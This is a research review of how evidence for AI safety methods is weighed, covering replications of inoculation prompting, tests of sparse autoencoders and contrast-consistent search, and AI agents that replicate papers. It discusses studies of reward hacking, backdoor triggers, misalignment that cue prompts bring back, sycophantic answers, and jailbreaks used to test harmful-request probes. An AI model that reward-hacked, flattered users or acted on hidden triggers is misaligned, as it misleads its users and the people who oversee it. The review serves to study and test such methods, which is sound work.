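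Having two teams also exposed a disagreement about inoculation prompts that describe only half of the training data. In the discussion below the announcement, a member of Tan's team expected such prompts to work poorly, as they had in the team's experiments on backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). A member of the other team replied that they had used such prompts successfully on a half-and-half mixture of correct code and reward hacks. Either team working alone might have reported its own result as a general rule.

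Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in production training, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which cites a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The training was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, which neither of the two original papers had tried. This adoption shows that Anthropic thought the method worth using on models it sells. It is weaker as an independent check, because Wichers's paper has two authors who work at Anthropic and others who held its research fellowships.

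### Repeating an effect without confirming its cause

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran seven set-ups from the two papers and raised a problem that simple repetition would have missed. The inoculation prompt appears only in training, so a model might learn to show what it has learned only when the prompt is present. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, regardless of its meaning. The model's bad behaviour would then decline in testing, where the prompt is absent, and the good behaviour it was supposed to learn might decline too.

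Riché and Warncke tested whether inoculation prompts work partly by acting as cues. They tried irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, and in some set-ups these also suppressed what the model had learned. In one set-up, meant to teach a model to answer in French without being playful, the standard inoculation prompt suppressed the French too. They then reworded the prompt thousands of times so that no fixed sentence could serve as a cue. This often brought back the wanted behaviour, but usually some of the unwanted behaviour as well. They conclude that cues explain part of the effect in at least some cases, though they couldn't say how much. Each data point came from only one training run.

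Cues are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both original teams found that irrelevant prompts did much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar comparison on three further models. There, strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that called for the bad behaviour reduced it more than placebos did. The prompt's meaning evidently matters, though the size of the cue effect seems to vary between set-ups.

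A developer needs to know the cause because a cue can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with inoculation prompts on three datasets and found no misalignment on the usual test questions. The misalignment returned when they added an instruction that resembled the inoculation prompt, sometimes when that instruction had the opposite meaning. Tan's team had already noticed that "You write secure code" could set off misbehaviour in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Training a model on its own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, generally reduced the problem without removing it. The experiments were small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues still think the method may be worth using if developers know its limits.

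Riché and Warncke were both on Tan's team, and Tan is an author of the paper by Dubiński and colleagues. This overlap would weaken a confirmation, but it is hardly a reason to discount negative results. In Danchev's data, only 28 of 2,514 pairs of papers with a shared author disagreed, so it is unusual for researchers to publish evidence against their own earlier results. Tan's team also changed its paper's title for the ICLR conference version, replacing the claim that the method can "suppress" a trait with the claim that it can "reduce" one.

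### Successful repeats of a narrow claim

A replication can confirm the original result without showing that the method does what users want. Wichers and colleagues measured sycophancy by how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a rebuilt version of that test, with 16 inoculation prompts in two positions. Placing the prompt after the user's message cut agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, which would count as a successful replication if agreement were the only measure. But in every condition the model properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of its responses. More often it refused the task, gave no usable answer, or kept the user's mistake while appearing to disagree.

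The same gap appears on a larger scale with sparse autoencoders. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published work applying the method to small open language models. Weeks later, in October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published work applying it to a one-layer language model. Both groups found features that were easier to interpret than the models' individual neurons. As with inoculation prompting, the idea was already circulating. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had published early results in December 2022, and Sharkey also co-wrote the September paper.

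Other teams then built SAEs for much larger models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemma. So many replications on such different models leave little doubt that SAEs can turn activations into features that people recognise. But they provide almost no evidence on whether those features help with safety tasks such as detecting harmful requests, because researchers could have extracted the features just as well if they had no practical value. Testing their usefulness required comparing SAEs with simpler methods. Those comparisons came later and mostly went badly for SAEs.

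### Why replications are missing

Many good results have no replication, even in richer fields. da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, looked for repeats of 89 medical studies that each had more than 2,000 citations. They accepted only repeats that were at least as large or used a stronger design, including analyses that pooled several trials. Only 24 studies had one, and 20 of those results held up. All seven of the early-stage cancer trials had a repeat, compared with 17 of the 81 randomised trials. Perhaps few people will pay to repeat a large trial that has already convinced them. A missing replication can therefore mean either that nobody doubted the result or that nobody cared about it.

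Outsiders often can't attempt to replicate alignment results because a company has kept the necessary material private. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A developer might announce that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts but withhold the prompts and the instructions it gave to the people who rated the answers. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure currently on offer, but outsiders still could not reproduce the main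 safety claims because Anthropic had redacted important sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

Secrecy can be justified, since publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may itself be dangerous. One proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to publish their test materials where this is safe and show them to a confidential panel where it is not. If even a panel can't see the materials, authors could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. A conference can enforce this only on the papers it receives, and many safety claims appear only in company reports. But a funder could apply the same rule and give little weight to any result that nobody outside the developer has been able to examine.

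Closed models cause a milder version of the problem. Tan's team trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid service, so other researchers can repeat those experiments only while OpenAI offers the model, and they can't inspect its activations to see what changed. The team also repeated several experiments on Qwen models, which anyone can download. A result on at least one open model is a good sign because critics can test it.

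Unpublished failures can make a worthless method look well replicated. Suppose 20 teams each try a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a positive result. If teams publish only positive results, readers may see an independent confirmation and never learn of the 19 or so failures. Danchev and colleagues suspected something similar in biology. In their sample, 93% of published findings agreed on the direction of a drug's effect, while only 41% of the effects in data collected by robots held across experimental conditions. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is what one would expect if researchers don't publish contradictory results. The risk is high for a method such as inoculation prompting, which a student can try in a few days and quietly abandon. Asking several groups whether they tried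 a method and dropped it may reveal more than searching the literature again.

### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could make replication easy enough to become routine, and Salunkhe and colleagues tested how close they are to doing so. Four agents each tried to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each attempt, the agent received the paper, any materials its authors had released and a fixed amount of computing time. A separate language model checked the agents' logs and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper.

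| What the authors had released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% |
| Code and data, no trained model | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Many of the failures were plainly the agents' fault. Every agent failed on most of the papers, even when Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that everything necessary was available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents gave up early. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. None of the agents used the strongest models of 2026, so agents could probably now succeed much more often. Recent models already score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older test limited to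 papers whose released code is known to work.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, specifically to replicate research papers. Faraday is a fairly small model that plans the experiments and directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. Each task is to recreate a blacked-out graph from a paper within an hour, using a seventh of one graphics processor. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of tasks from machine learning papers and on 60% of tasks about the use of AI in science, a field it had not trained on.

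A high score in these tests means that the agent made a good attempt, but it doesn't show whether the paper is right. The grade averages five criteria, including how well the results match the original graph and how sensibly the agent used its computing budget. Many of the experiments were too large for the time limit, so the agents ran smaller versions. If an effect appears only in large models or after long training, a faithful small version will miss it. Falck and colleagues point out that papers always leave out some details, so an agent has to guess them, and a wrong guess can look the same as a false result.

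An agent's failure to reproduce a result should count only slightly against it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of sound results, the best rate in the table, and wrongly confirms 5% of unsound ones (an invented figure). The likelihood ratio of a failure is 59% divided by 95%, or about 0.6, which lowers a 50% chance that the result is sound to 38%. A success has a ratio of about 8 and raises the chance to 89%. If the agent has to write the code itself and reproduces only 15% of sound results, a failure lowers the chance from 50% to 47%, while a success still raises it to 75%. Failures will carry more weight as agents improve, because better agents will fail less often on sound results.

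Running the same agent ten times doesn't provide ten independent replications, because every run may misread the paper in the same way. Others also need to be able to check the agent's work. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run. A funder paying for an agent to replicate a paper should ask for those logs, which can show whether the agent tested the method properly or stopped at the first error.

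## Negative results and comparisons with simpler methods

A successful replication shows that a method's effect is real. To find out whether the method is worth using, researchers need a test it could lose, usually against something simpler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful method wins a fair comparison 70% of the time and a useless one wins 10% of the time. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 7 and raises a 50% chance that the method is useful to 88%. A loss has a ratio of 30% divided by 90%, or one-third, and lowers the chance to 25%. A demonstration chosen by the method's developers is much weaker evidence than either result, because developers can usually find one attractive example even for a useless method.

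The lack of a published comparison with simpler methods is not evidence for a method, since people may never have run one, or may have run one, got a disappointing result and moved on. By early 2025, researchers had spent more than a year improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and had published at least eight designs. Yet Kantamneni and colleagues listed three studies in which SAEs had helped with practical tasks, each of a single example. They knew of only two negative results. In one, a model's own neurons separated geographical facts better than SAE features did. In the other, simpler methods were better than SAEs at making a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons.

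Kantamneni and colleagues found this shortage of negative results surprising. Between January and March 2025, three teams, including theirs, published comparisons unfavourable to SAEs, so the earlier shortage didn't mean that SAEs were hard to beat.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on recognising harmful requests that look unlike the training examples, because they expected SAEs to do well at this task. A linear probe can use every number in a model's activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should be less likely to do so.

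They used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained the probes on 4,046 requests. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The final test had 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless variations that were not in the training data.

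The team measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also handled new requests of the familiar kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

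Smith and colleagues had trained their SAEs on ordinary text and suspected that the SAEs had therefore missed features specific to conversation. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information useful to the probe.

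The experiment doesn't show why the SAE did poorly. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE failed to learn the concepts, which better training could fix. The team found the result disheartening but said it wouldn't have changed direction on this evidence alone. It cut back its SAE research only after other groups had reported similar failures.

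### A hundred more tasks and a better baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks because any one task may happen to suit one method. They tested probes on questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether a place was in Manhattan, or whether an athlete played basketball. They did most of the work on Gemma 2 and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1.

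The team tested whether an SAE probe would help a researcher who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation examples and scored it on separate test examples, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When training data was plentiful, the SAE probe did best on the validation examples for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it slightly lowered the average test score.

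They then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour meaningful features. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much more common than the other, and assigned random labels to up to half of the examples. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. They also generalised worse than a standard linear probe when the test inputs differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

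These results conflicted with an earlier Anthropic study, in which Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers. Those classifiers used activations from the whole prompt, while Kantamneni's used only those at the last token (a word or part of a word). When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use the whole prompt too, the share of datasets on which they beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines were still limited to the last token, and the share fell to 8.7% once the team gave the baselines a good way of using the whole prompt as well. Much of the apparent advantage had come from the extra text, and an evaluator who saw only the 19.6% figure could easily have credited it to SAEs.

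### Steering and the replies from SAE supporters

SAEs also attracted interest as a way to steer models, which means amplifying a feature inside the model to push its output towards a concept, such as baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for steering and for detecting concepts, using two Gemma 2 models and lists of 500 concepts. A language model gave each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

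| Method | Detecting concepts (average AUC) | Steering (average score out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the feature's existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, choosing the feature with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
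| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It beat SAEs at both tasks. Wu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method, ReFT-r1, was better than SAEs, but they also reported that plain prompting beat ReFT-r1 at steering.

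Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but did worse than SAEs at steering, so a result on one task may not hold for another. The table also suggests that the SAEs scored poorly at detection largely because of their labels. Choosing features with labelled examples raised their score from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels, which were written by a language model, partly explained the SAEs' results.

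Two later papers took up this defence. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, pointed out that researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it did nothing useful, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying another feature, associated with hair, produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. To find more useful features like this one, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether its associated words became more likely.

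With only the features that did best on this check, SAEs scored 0.546 and 0.470 for steering at two layers of the larger Gemma model, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. Part of that gain did not come from the check, because Arad and colleagues' own run without it already scored 0.293 and 0.387. The comparison with rival methods also slightly favors SAEs, since the check removes concepts with unpromising features from the SAE average, while the other methods are scored on every concept. Prompting still scored about twice as high, at 1.07.

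Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag. On several sites, the features they chose steered about as well as LoRA. The method also worked at a layer they had not used to develop it. As a check, they steered with 100 randomly chosen features under their original labels and got poor results similar to those in AxBench.

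The two sets of results are compatible because SAE features with automatic labels steer badly, while carefully chosen ones can steer fairly well. But finding good features this way takes labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs was that they needed none. Prompting still worked better, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production than in research. Choosing the features is still a problem. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), amplifying more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering with any of the selection methods tested, and past a certain number it often made steering worse.

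### SAEs with random parts

Probing and steering show whether SAEs are useful, while Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a model's real features. Nobody knows what the real features of a language model are, so the team made artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each data point combined about 20 of them in a space of 100 dimensions. They then trained four leading SAE designs on this data, setting each to learn the correct number of features.

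When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real models, all four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs reconstructed the data fairly well, capturing about 71% of its variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design found three out of 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though how many it misses depends a good deal on its design.

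Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while preventing parts of them from learning properly. In their most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The resulting SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Normal SAE | SAE held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
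| Detecting a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling these SAEs "random" understates how much they had learned. The rule let each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting position, which leaves room for a lot of learning. When the team froze the directions completely, the fact-editing score fell to about 0.6 and reconstruction got much worse, although single-feature detection remained good.

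The experiment mainly weakens earlier evidence in favour of SAEs. If an SAE that has barely learned its features can score 0.87 for interpretability, a score of 0.90 has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it clearly beats these restricted versions.

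### The case for SAEs

Smith and colleagues stressed that no single failure should count for much, because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs. A small change to the opening example supports this. Suppose a useful but specialised method would win only 30% of fair comparisons, and a useless one 10%. One loss then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 and lowers a 50% chance that the method is useful only to 44%, but ten independent losses would lower it to about 7.5%. Smith and colleagues argue similarly that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

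However, the SAE tests aren't fully independent. All three teams that published in early 2025 used Gemma 2 models and the ready-made SAEs in Gemma Scope, so any fault in those SAEs would affect all their negative results. Kantamneni's repeat on Llama, with SAEs from another group, partly addresses this problem.

Another defence is that the faults can be fixed. Smith and colleagues think it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They were encouraged by the Matryoshka SAE, a new design that reduced a known problem in which one feature takes over part of another's role. The evidence on practical tasks is less encouraging, since Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was too small to distinguish from chance.

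SAEs did help find faults in datasets. While preparing their test of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most predictive SAE features responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to conflict with the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When they had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than a standard probe trained on the faulty labels.

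Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods could find these faults too. But they first noticed the CoLA fault with an SAE, and reproduced the finding with a standard probe when they already knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues said they might never have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes. A comparison made after a fault is known can't measure how much SAEs help researchers notice unknown faults. A fairer test would give some researchers SAEs and others simpler tools, hide faults in their datasets, and count how many each group found.

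### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs exist because researchers believed that superposition made most individual neurons unreadable. Two publications in 2026 questioned this belief.

To trace a circuit, the chain of internal steps behind a model's answer, researchers want as few active parts as possible. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which do much of its processing, gave as sparse a description as SAE features. These neurons are already part of the model, while an SAE has to be trained and loses information. Arora and Wu had also led the AxBench study, so this new evidence comes partly from the same critics.

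In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons often begin with one concept and branch out to related ones during training, which can make the result look arbitrary. One classic example of a muddled neuron, from an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he now thinks the neuron responds to a pointed V shape found in both images. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response.

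He also audited two language models. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small early model. In a random sample of 500 of its neurons, he now thinks about 70% have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, he estimates roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% more have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

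Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that these figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on several of the SAE studies, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that some of its examples still look mixed. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture.

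If Arora's and Cammarata's findings hold, a model's own neurons become the baseline that an SAE has to beat, and the early study of geographical facts suggests that this may be difficult. The findings don't make every SAE redundant, because many work on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads and adds to, and there is little reason to expect individual numbers there to have meanings of their own. Readable neurons also don't solve the problem found with SAEs, because a neuron may have a clear description and still be no help in detecting harmful requests. Given Korznikov's experiment, an evaluator would also want to know what the same audit finds in a network with partly random neurons before putting much weight on the 90% figure.

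### A method that one paper could refute

SAEs lost support gradually because no single test could settle whether they were useful. An earlier method for finding out what a model "knows" was based on a more precise claim, and it lost support mostly because of one follow-up paper.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, even if its answers are wrong or dishonest. Because people may not know the right labels for the questions that matter most, the team's method, contrast-consistent search, uses none. It takes a yes-or-no question and makes two versions, one ending in "yes" and one ending in "no". It then trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true, with as low a value as possible for

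(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

Here p₁ is the probability for the "yes" version and p₂ the probability for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its opposite should. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly.

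A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), which proved that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can satisfy it by detecting any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning a banana. It could give the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 if the question mentions a banana, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the probe would get a perfect score even though neither number depends on which version is true.

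The DeepMind team also ran experiments to test whether the theoretical flaw mattered in practice. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probes often learned to distinguish the two words instead of good reviews from bad ones. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, probes could learn to detect her opinion. The method appeared to find whatever stood out most in the activations, which in Burns's datasets had usually been the right answer.

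Later researchers used the criticism to decide what to fix. In 2024 Laurito and colleagues proposed removing distracting patterns like the banana before training the probe. This helped considerably, but they acknowledged that it couldn't separate the model's knowledge from what a character it is imitating would say. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for a consistent set of answers that the model could easily predict from one another, then trained the model on those answers. On some tests this worked as well as training on correct labels, but only for concepts that already stood out to the model, which is close to the limit that Farquhar and colleagues had identified.

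Researchers therefore kept pursuing the original aim after they gave up the original method. An evaluator who read only Burns's results in 2022 would have had good reason to be impressed, and the proof would have changed that judgement more than any number of further datasets like the original ones. Few negative results are this decisive. This one was possible because Burns and colleagues had defined exactly what their probe was supposed to find, whereas researchers have no agreed definition of the features that an SAE is supposed to find.

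### A checklist for a fair negative result

A badly designed test can make a good method look useless. Before relying on a negative result, an evaluator can check four things.

1. The baseline is strong and had a fair chance. Both sides should see the same information and get similar amounts of tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair rival for steering, because developers train models to follow instructions. That matters for someone studying how models work, but a developer who only wants a certain output can simply use the prompt.

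2. The testers implemented the method competently. A good sign is that they tried to rescue it before reporting failure, as Smith and colleagues did by retraining their SAEs on chat data. AxBench is weaker on this point, since better choices of feature later raised the SAEs' steering scores a great deal.

3. The method's authors would accept the task. The clearest evidence is that they had already claimed success on something similar. Anthropic's researchers had reported an advantage for SAE classifiers, so Kantamneni's probing tests were a reasonable challenge. It also helps if the testers explained beforehand why the method ought to do well, as both Smith's and Kantamneni's teams did.

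4. The test could have detected a benefit. Suppose two methods are each right about 90% of the time. With 100 test examples, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four percentage points between them, enough to hide a real improvement of two points. With 1,945 examples, the average in Kantamneni's datasets, the typical gap is about one point, and averaging over 113 datasets reduces it further. The task also has to leave room for improvement. Smith's linear probe was already almost perfect, so that experiment could show that SAEs were worse, but it could never have shown that they were better.

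## Use by sceptics and rival groups

Evaluators who can't judge a test of a method themselves can look at whose minds the test changed. A researcher who already likes the method may adopt it on thin evidence, but one with a reason to reject it will probably have seen it pass a harder test before adopting it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that enthusiasts for a line of research adopt 90% of its good methods and 60% of its bad ones, while sceptics adopt 30% of the good ones and 3% of the bad ones. The table shows how an evaluator who gave a method a 50% chance of being good should revise that estimate when either group adopts or rejects it.

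| Decision | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the method is good |
|---|---|---|
| An enthusiast adopts it | 1.5 | 60% |
| A sceptic adopts it | 10 | 91% |
| A sceptic rejects it | 0.72 | 42% |
| An enthusiast rejects it | 0.25 | 20% |

Adoption of a method is most informative when it comes from people who were inclined to reject it. If sceptics adopt 30% of good methods and only 3% of bad ones, a good method is 10 times as likely as a bad one to be adopted by them. If something other than merit led them to adopt 15% of the bad ones, a good method would be only twice as likely to be adopted.

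Adoption is better evidence of a method's merit when the adopter had reasons to avoid it. A declared critic who adopts the method has to admit a mistake in public. A competing laboratory uses staff time and computing on an idea that brings credit to someone else. A researcher with a rival method may lose the most, because every success for the other method makes their own less useful. Wu's team was in that position when it reported that plain prompting steered models better than ReFT-r1, the method it had just invented. Its report is therefore better evidence for prompting than praise from somebody with nothing to lose.

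The cost to a laboratory is the easiest to overestimate. A large company loses little by assigning a few researchers to a competitor's method, and doing so keeps it from falling behind if the method turns out to matter.

### How three companies came to train SAEs

By the summer of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models far larger than those in the first experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the early successes.

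Adoption by three competitors is much stronger evidence for a method if they decided independently than if two of them followed the third. Suppose an evaluator gives sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a 10% chance of being a major advance, and one company's independent decision to adopt them has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent decisions would raise the chance to 75%, but if two of the companies were only following the third, it would rise to 25%.

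Google DeepMind's interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) probably reflected both merit and fashion. In a progress update from early 2024, its interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals, and it modelled the update on Anthropic's monthly ones. But the team tested Anthropic's technical advice for itself. Some SAE features "die" in training, meaning they stop responding to any text. Anthropic had proposed a remedy called ghost grads, an extra term in the training objective that pushes dead features back into use. DeepMind found that it worked less well than the older remedy of resetting the dead features. The team then found a change that made ghost grads competitive, but still saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried some of Anthropic's other recommendations and adopted only one, a setting of the training algorithm.

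These were real checks by a rival, but they tested how to train an SAE, not whether a trained SAE was useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, when his team was improving its reconstruction scores without knowing whether better scores made SAEs more useful. The team made progress when it started asking what it could do with the technique.

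DeepMind's adoption of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was partial evidence of their merit. It showed that a second group of experts could make SAEs work on bigger models and thought them promising. Nanda still considers them good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But DeepMind's adoption couldn't show that SAEs were better than simpler tools, because DeepMind compared the two only after it had committed to SAEs.

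Although the companies compete for customers, their interpretability teams were also working on something close to a shared research programme. Nanda had worked at Anthropic before he joined DeepMind. Jeff Wu, who worked on OpenAI's SAEs, is listed under Anthropic in the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues. His co-authors on the review include Nanda, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and Stephen Casper of MIT, a prominent critic of SAE research. DeepMind's team also doesn't seem to have had a competing method that SAEs would have made obsolete.

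### Two early dissenters

Casper had argued for years that interpretability researchers should show that their methods work on practical tasks. On 5 May 2024 he made his doubts testable by publishing ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, each with a probability. The paper came out later that month. By his count, it achieved the three things he thought more likely than not and none of the other seven, which included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods could.

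Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each success to which he had assigned probability p, and −p points for each failure. The total is therefore the number of successes minus the number he had expected. It came to −0.74, because he had expected 3.74 successes and saw three. This small shortfall gives little support to his harsher suggestion that the research might be serving Anthropic's image more than safety. His complaint that Anthropic had shown attractive examples without comparing SAEs to anything else was more substantial.

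Some readers defended the paper, saying that it mattered whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model, and that outsiders could run many of the other tests but not that one. Another asked why the paper's steering examples didn't count as practical. Casper answered that a fair test would start with a fixed list of changes to make to the model and then see whether SAEs could make them. He admitted that a good comparison would be difficult, because SAEs need so much computing before anyone can use them.

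The comparisons published in early 2025 mostly supported Casper's complaint. He kept his view of SAEs, and the people working on them moved towards it. In December 2025 DeepMind's team listed him among those who had argued for its new approach before the team did. Researchers have reason to resist a critic's standard that makes their own earlier work look worse, so the team's decision to accept his is good evidence that the standard was sound.

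*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) describes how Daniel Tan joined and then left what he calls the "nascent SAE bandwagon". He was later the lead author of one of the two original papers on inoculation prompting. A paper on sparse feature circuits, which use SAE features to trace how a model reaches an answer, had convinced him to join. He built a tool for viewing these circuits at a hackathon, then worked on extending them in a training phase that Nanda ran for MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. The results were middling, and he began to suspect that existing SAEs weren't good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He also searched a small Gemma model for the circuits behind its refusals and found little of interest.

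He announced his departure in December 2024, three months before DeepMind cut back, and felt conflicted because everyone else seemed to be getting more optimistic. He said longtime critics of interpretability were withdrawing their doubts. An evaluator relying on converted sceptics might therefore have become more confident in SAEs just before SAEs did poorly in the main comparisons.

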